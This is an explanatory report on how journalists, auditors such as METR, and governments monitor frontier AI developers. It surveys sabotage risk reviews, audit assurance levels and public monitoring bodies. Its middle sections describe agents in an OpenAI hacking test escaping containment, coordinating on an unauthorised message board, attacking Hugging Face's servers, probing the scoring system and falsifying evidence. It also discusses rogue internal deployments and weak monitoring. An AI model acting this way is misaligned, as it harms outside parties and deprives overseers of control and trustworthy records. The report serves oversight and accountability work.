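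Two dozen sources is a lot for a story about company secrets, but like the people who call whistleblower groups, they are not a representative sample of the staff, so the story can't establish how many people "many" refers to. Some worked outside the two companies. Much of what the sources supplied was opinion, which the Associated Press's rules would generally keep out of an anonymously sourced story, although here the news was that people held those opinions.

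Neither company denied the account in its published reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial modestly supports the story, because OpenAI had quickly rejected the claim about its lawyers in September.

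Within two days, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) attributed the claim to more than two dozen "employees", although Mills had written "sources" and had described some as outsiders. Anyone who uses press reports as evidence needs to check how the original report describes its sources.

### Evidence from finance and local news

There is no systematic count of who exposes misconduct in AI, but there is one for corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than management, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

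Journalists exposed nearly twice as many of the frauds in the study as the main securities regulator did, although the study can't count frauds that nobody discovered. The study also shows the risks to sources. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties changed significantly. Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare than in other industries. In healthcare, the law often lets them claim part of the money the government recovers, but AI whistleblowers seldom have a comparable reward.

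Reporting may also deter misconduct. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, compared changes in violations and penalties at listed companies' local facilities after a newspaper closed with changes at facilities in places that had not lost a paper. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. Newspapers often close in struggling areas, where companies might break rules anyway, but the researchers found that local economic conditions did not explain the result.

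The increase in violations is small. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the extra misconduct was more serious, though a few big fines can skew that figure. The true effect could be greater, because regulators may also catch less misconduct once a newspaper stops giving them leads. The finding doesn't fully apply to AI developers, which the world's press already follows closely. It may apply better to a data centre in a town with no reporter.

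### What gets covered

Editors choose stories that people will read, and an AI that escapes its controls makes a better story than a change to a compliance document. Headlines can also make the same event look more or less alarming. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The Irish Times published *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), while NPR published *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said that on two SEC sites, the models had accessed only public information.

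Sources also have their own aims. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have repeatedly clashed with their companies over strategy. Someone who loses an argument about a launch can reopen it by calling a reporter. The information may still be true, but the reporter is likely to hear the losing side's best evidence first.

Companies can offer or withhold interviews and early access to products. In 2005, Google stopped speaking to the technology site CNET after the site published personal details about Google's chief executive that a reporter had found by searching Google. The boycott was meant to last a year but ended after about two months. Reporters who rely on confidential sources have less to lose from such treatment than those who cover product launches.

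### Publishers that sell to AI companies or sue them

News organisations also have a financial interest in the companies they investigate. The New York Times, which broke the story of the emails, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. In 2025 it licensed its journalism to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million over five years. Axios accepted funding from OpenAI in 2025 to expand its local news service.

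Vox Media announced its own deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published Piper's second article. The negotiations evidently did not stop her investigation, but readers would not know if an editor had dropped an article because of a conflict of interest.

Research on advertising suggests that such conflicts affect some outlets more than others. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared mutual funds' advertising with later coverage in five American publications. Three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised with them. The researchers found no such pattern at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Large newspapers may resist advertisers because no single one provides much of their revenue, so a licensing deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars could be harder to resist.

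### Who pays for AI reporting

Investigations are expensive, and some newsrooms rely on grants to cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for early-career reporters to work at outlets such as TIME and NBC News. Its funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both funders worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Even if they never see a draft, their money can affect how many reporters cover those risks instead of other subjects, such as working conditions in data labelling. The Pulitzer Center, another nonprofit, supports reporting on AI's effects on communities through its AI Accountability Network.

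AI companies fund journalism too. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each pledged $2.5 million in cash and another $2.5 million in software credits to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. The programme pays for fellows at American newspapers to develop AI tools for their newsrooms. The fellows' job is not to investigate AI companies, but their newspapers may come to depend on the donors' software.

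## What can auditors with inside access establish?

Unlike reporters, who rely on leaks, auditors get their evidence from the company they audit, on terms that it sets. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that examined the Hugging Face break-in, has published an unusual amount about those terms. It has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025, so outsiders can follow how METR's access and opinion changed.

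### One review from draft to publication

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

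An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process. The process began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that marked the passages it planned to redact from the public version. METR's task was to comment on the argument and the redactions. Anthropic's report covered only sabotage, so METR did not examine whether the models could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon.

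Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, an evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability during tests. Another was that Anthropic had not held back anything a researcher would consider essential. The public can't see the answers, but METR asked the company to let its employees read them. This is a sensible precaution, since a false statement is riskier when colleagues can see it.

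As a further check, METR asked to interview employees who did not know what Anthropic had written. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could arrange private conversations with them and with other staff. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview is a weak check.

METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making it look good. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.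 Nobody could have caught this mistake from public documents alone.

METR had to take other answers on trust. Anthropic estimated the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, but METR could not verify the figure directly. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its scaling policy.

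Anthropic asked METR to give its opinion of the redactions publicly, which offers some protection to readers who can't see what is missing. The cuts were fairly small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models. METR thought competitors could plausibly benefit from the missing details, and confirmed that the public version marked every cut. METR's conclusion relied on some redacted material about how far Opus 4 had advanced, so it recommended that Anthropic summarize that material. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate, but did not publish the number.

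A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the company would use this right to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, but METR would have had little recourse if the company had interpreted the right differently.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how confident Anthropic could be that the model had no hidden bad aims, since a model might recognise that it was being tested without this showing in its written reasoning. METR still thought serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

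An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues. The fixes improved the report, but they also meant that the public review described a stronger document than the one METR first received.

### The reviews of 2026

METR dealt with that problem in its next two reviews by publishing one assessment of the original report and another of the revised report. It recommended that people read the first assessment.

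In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

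The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report.

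METR accepted the conclusion anyway because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had done so. Anthropic planned corrections, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate. A pass-or-fail verdict would not have shown that the conclusion was believable but the argument for it was poor.

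In both reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. That evidence comes too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model, and much less of it exists for models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was far longer, at 186 pages, and included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse.

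*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the section in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept its conclusions.

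Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

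A year earlier, METR had found the analysis mostly adequate. To show that a weak model is safe, a developer needs little more than evidence of its limitations. As models improve, that argument stops working, and the developer has to show that its safeguards would hold or that the model has no tendency to cause harm, which is much harder to prove in either case.

### Evaluators with staff access

By then Anthropic had changed the terms for future reviews. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

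On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun work on this basis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic gave them company hardware and places to work, and could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

This was a big change from METR's assessment of a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1, six weeks earlier. There, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also run its own tests for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text.

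The first results of the new arrangement came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR would probably not have published the second finding if it wanted only to please Anthropic.

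Readers could check little of the reasoning, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Under the new terms, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

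The explanation is plausible, because competitors probably would have liked to see that evidence. It is also convenient, because evidence about the speed of AI research is valuable to rivals for the same reason that it matters for safety. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to read it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. Although Anthropic could no longer block METR's conclusions, it could still prevent people from checking them by redacting the evidence.

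Gyges (2026) dismissed the plan before it began. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* notes that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. A bank supervisor is a government employee with legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also argues that the two organisations are too close, socially and financially, for METR to be independent. The November review shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but it doesn't answer the objection that METR lacks authority. If METR found something alarming, it could say so within the limits of the redactions, and Anthropic would decide what to do next.

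### Assessing four companies together

Most outside testing takes place around the release of a particular model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, instead assessed whole companies over a fixed month, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything.

The participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. An Anthropic employee had separately arranged for a METR researcher to test the company's defences from inside, and METR used those findings too.

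METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

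The publication rules were better than in METR's earlier work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. But no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

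METR disclosed the compromises it had made. Any company could withdraw before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out, or whether the four stayed because they had little to fear. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

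The report's general finding is fairly reliable despite these compromises, since the companies had no reason to make their agents look more dangerous than they were. But an investor or regulator would learn very little from it about which of the four companies had the worst safeguards.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

Two months later, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, did damage outside the company. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, using several models and tens of thousands of agents. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had switched off the cyber safeguards that its public products have. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

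Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion and said it believed AI agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026). OpenAI says in its technical report that it connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, told the company and began to contain the agents. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. By METR's later timeline, the attack had begun on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI made the connection.

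Hugging Face initially told the public far more about the attack by OpenAI's agents than OpenAI did. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points, and the company promised more within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR's, but still left some things undisclosed, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

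Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days. They questioned how the company had assembled the data it gave them, so it invited them back to clarify this, and then a third time to see a more complete set. They spent six days there in total and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

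The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used a shared message board without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also corrected the common explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scoring worked, because many of them had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

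METR could not have established any of this from public documents. But its three investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's data was also missing a small part of the activity. The attacking agents had tampered with some of the evidence, leaving small falsifications in about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated.

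OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and METR's narrow scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not whether executives had ignored warnings beforehand. Evidence on that question came a month later, when The New York Times reported the two employees' emails about monitoring.

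OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges having considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. In October, OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact at the company, which is unlikely to have eased that worry.

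The two reports published together on 26 August also provide only limited independent confirmation of each other. OpenAI based its report partly on METR's investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or try to confirm its claims.

Preparing records for an auditor can also turn up problems before the auditor has read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some records. These contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

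### Levels of assurance

METR's reviews differ so much in access and scope that readers learn very little from the phrase "independently reviewed". In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed standard levels of audit to fix this. Brundage had by then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing. His co-authors came from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and others that might carry out audits and so stand to gain from demand for them.

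Under one definition, frontier AI auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. That access could include training processes, how computing power is allocated, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They measure how much confidence an audit can justify, so a company could do well or badly in an audit at any level.

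| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
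| AAL-3 | Few assumptions taken on trust; covers the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2025 review, with its checklist and single interview, fits AAL-1. The work of its six staff inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, at least in the access they had. But Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. METR has concentrated on what models might do on their own and on how they speed up research, so a developer could get a good review from METR and still have poor information security.

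No audit of a frontier developer can yet rule out serious deception, so every audit relies to some extent on the company's honesty. Auditors can make lying harder, for instance by interviewing staff separately, but a company that controls the data could still hide something important.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated checks. METR's November review shows the need for this, because it covered models that Anthropic had almost four months earlier.

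To keep standards up, the proposal calls for an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work. The authors hope that insurers and government buyers will give developers a reason to take audits seriously by asking about them before offering cover or signing a contract.

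### What would auditors check against?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, but AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, many of which Stelling and colleagues found vague. An auditor could therefore truthfully certify that a developer had followed a policy that required almost nothing. For example, an audit could have confirmed that Grok 4.1 Thinking met xAI's honesty threshold, but this would not have made the public any safer.

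Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks the problem is more fundamental than lax policies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify cleanly. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the model safer or only better at passing the tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it.

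The proposal's definition of auditing partly addresses this objection, because it covers more than confirming a company's claims. The auditor should also evaluate the company's practices against regulations and industry best practice, and should be free to choose its own measures instead of accepting the company's. METR did roughly this in May 2026, when it rejected Anthropic's survey as evidence even though no rule set a quality standard for surveys. Checking modest claims also has some value. The error about training pressure came to light because METR asked Anthropic to confirm an assumption and then pressed for details.

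This reply works better for some risks than for others. Information security has established standards, so an auditor can say with some authority that a company's defences are poor. Best practice on loss of control is immature, so the auditor has to rely on expert judgment. METR's judgment may well be good, but a company could hire a less demanding evaluator and get a more favourable answer, and outsiders would struggle to tell which evaluator was right.

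Cotra proposes publishing the evidence about risk so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard that will be when the most informative evidence is also commercially valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public gets a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators get the full report. A regulator with enough technical staff to understand the full report could then check the auditor's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

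## What can governments and international bodies monitor?

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build technical expertise by measuring AI themselves, much as they measure inflation or road traffic.

### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic wanted governments to look for harms from AI systems already in use, follow research through publications and standard tests, and judge how mature AI had become in fields such as medicine and national security. Governments would also track who controlled the talent, data and computing power.

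Whittlestone and Clark modelled their proposal partly on a 2019 study in which NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continually, because companies keep updating their systems.

Officials would set the aims and keep the core data, while universities and companies would do some of the work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark gave no figure for the cost. The scheme could range from extra projects in existing agencies to a new department. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with pilot projects that met a specific policy need, since a measurement body could otherwise produce data that nobody used.

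Whittlestone and Clark's scheme would have revealed little about how developers make decisions, because governments would have examined only what an ordinary customer could see, not companies' internal information. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) later considered how the British government could monitor the development of large general-purpose models as well as their use.

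British and American government institutes now test some models before release, which goes further than the 2021 proposal. Progress on the rest of the proposal is uneven. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers only quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Universities still compile much of the broader data. Whittlestone and Clark worried that projects outside government might not last, but Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics, has appeared since 2017.

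The 2021 paper also predicted that if governments did nothing, the private sector would pay for measurement that suited its commercial interests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers and is 49% owned by Meta, published a test of chemical risks that it had developed through a partnership with the US government's AI centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). This is the kind of partnership the paper recommended if officials decided what the test should measure, but it is closer to what the paper warned about if Scale decided.

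### Who monitors AI now

Several bodies now gather evidence for governments without having enforcement as their main job.

| Body | Mandate | Main sources | Coverage of developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science for policymakers without recommending policies | Published research and company documents | Counts and describes safety frameworks |
| UN scientific panel | Assess non-military AI every year | Published research | General findings, and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in |
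| OECD reporting framework | Collect voluntary reports on how companies manage risk | Companies' own answers | Practices as companies describe them |
| OECD incident monitor | Track harms and hazards involving AI | News reports | Events that reach the press |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study safeguards | Access that developers agree to give | Mostly indirect, through weaknesses in safeguards |
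| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluate models and develop testing standards | Access that developers agree to give | Little that the public can read |
| Stanford AI Index | Compile annual statistics | Public data, surveys and incident databases | Which kinds of test results companies publish |

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to an International AI Safety Report (2026) press release. The report's most quoted finding about developers is that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

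That number may include companies that first published frameworks before 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the report's November 2025 update, describes 12 companies as having published their own frameworks in 2025. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which names 12 companies with such policies, dates the earliest to September 2023. In either case, the figure counts documents and doesn't measure implementation, which the Australian summary adds "can be mixed".

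### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*.

The UN's AI panel wrote its first report within about three months of its first meeting in March 2026. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which gives outside experts far more time to review drafts, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A slow report on AI would be out of date before it appeared, so the AI panel also issues short briefs between its annual reports.

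The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel cited the International AI Safety Report for this passage, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. The two documents are therefore not separate evidence on this point.

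The panel's first brief, in September, was more specific and assessed the Hugging Face break-in. It concluded that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel was more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. International bodies had rarely examined one company's failure so soon after it happened, but the panel had no power to demand OpenAI's records.

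Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations.

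The Dialogue does not itself gather evidence on developers, but the consultations beforehand showed what governments wanted from it. Governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

### Company questionnaires and incident counts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Because the questions are the same for every company, the answers are easier to compare than the companies' safety frameworks. However, a company can answer vaguely or not take part. The framework was updated in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process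 in the texts they adopted a month later, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find reports of AI incidents in the news, so it can't find an incident the press hasn't covered. For instance, it could not have picked up the AI agents on the German wiki until Reuters wrote about them, more than three months after the agents arrived.

Stanford's AI Index has a similar problem. Nearly every leading developer publishes detailed results on what its models can do, but reporting on tests of qualities such as fairness and privacy "remains spotty", according to the 2026 edition, quoted in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The Index instead uses two incident databases, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Many more people were using AI in 2025, so the increase doesn't show that companies had become more careless.

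### The British and American institutes

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some took far longer to break than others. This suggests that some developers put much more work into their safeguards than others, a difference that might not be clear from their published policies.

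The American institute is part of NIST. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later, President Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found that the order gave no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model was powerful enough to be covered. They also mention that the government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, so developers may feel less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies.

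By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). On 24 November it did ask for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). But the public can't learn from a guide to testing methods what the centre has found out about any particular company.

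### What only public bodies can do

A legislature can require every developer to answer the same questions, including developers that would never volunteer for an audit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, proposes compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers. Without such rules, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Officials would still need to read the reports carefully because, according to the paper, benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

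Governments can also handle secrets that a company would not give to a nonprofit. Officials with security clearance can compare a developer's account of its defences with intelligence about who is trying to steal its models. A body that can demand records can also compare companies openly, because it depends less than METR does on their goodwill.

When companies report confidentially, the public may learn nothing. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose more than 150 partners include AI companies, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concentrate on disclosure "behind closed doors". Its researchers reviewed public documents from 13 organisations, so they could measure what companies published but not how much they told officials in private. The warning is therefore an informed judgment about the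 direction of policy, and the review provides firmer evidence of what the public still can't see.

Leading companies had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. They had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their usage policies, and other companies had made little. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the public can't tell how common most other kinds of misuse are. The researchers found no published work by providers on the abuse of workers in their supply chains.

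The Partnership on AI hopes to fill part of this gap with its Global AI Progress Hub, announced at the Global Dialogue on 6 July. Organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and a separate annual report will assess the records. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the partnership, said the field lacked "proof", but the hub will start from organisations' accounts of their own work. Partnership on AI (2026) describes no process for checking individual entries. It names two early contributors, a BBC production studio and a think tank's series on AI, and neither trains frontier models. Partners are helping to fund the hub, and the public will not have access until spring 2027.

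### Why governments may hold back

A government that monitors AI companies may also be their customer. Three days after his order on access to new models, Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that refuses a military use on safety grounds could lose business from the same government that assesses its safety. Officials who rely on a model also have a reason not to disclose its faults.

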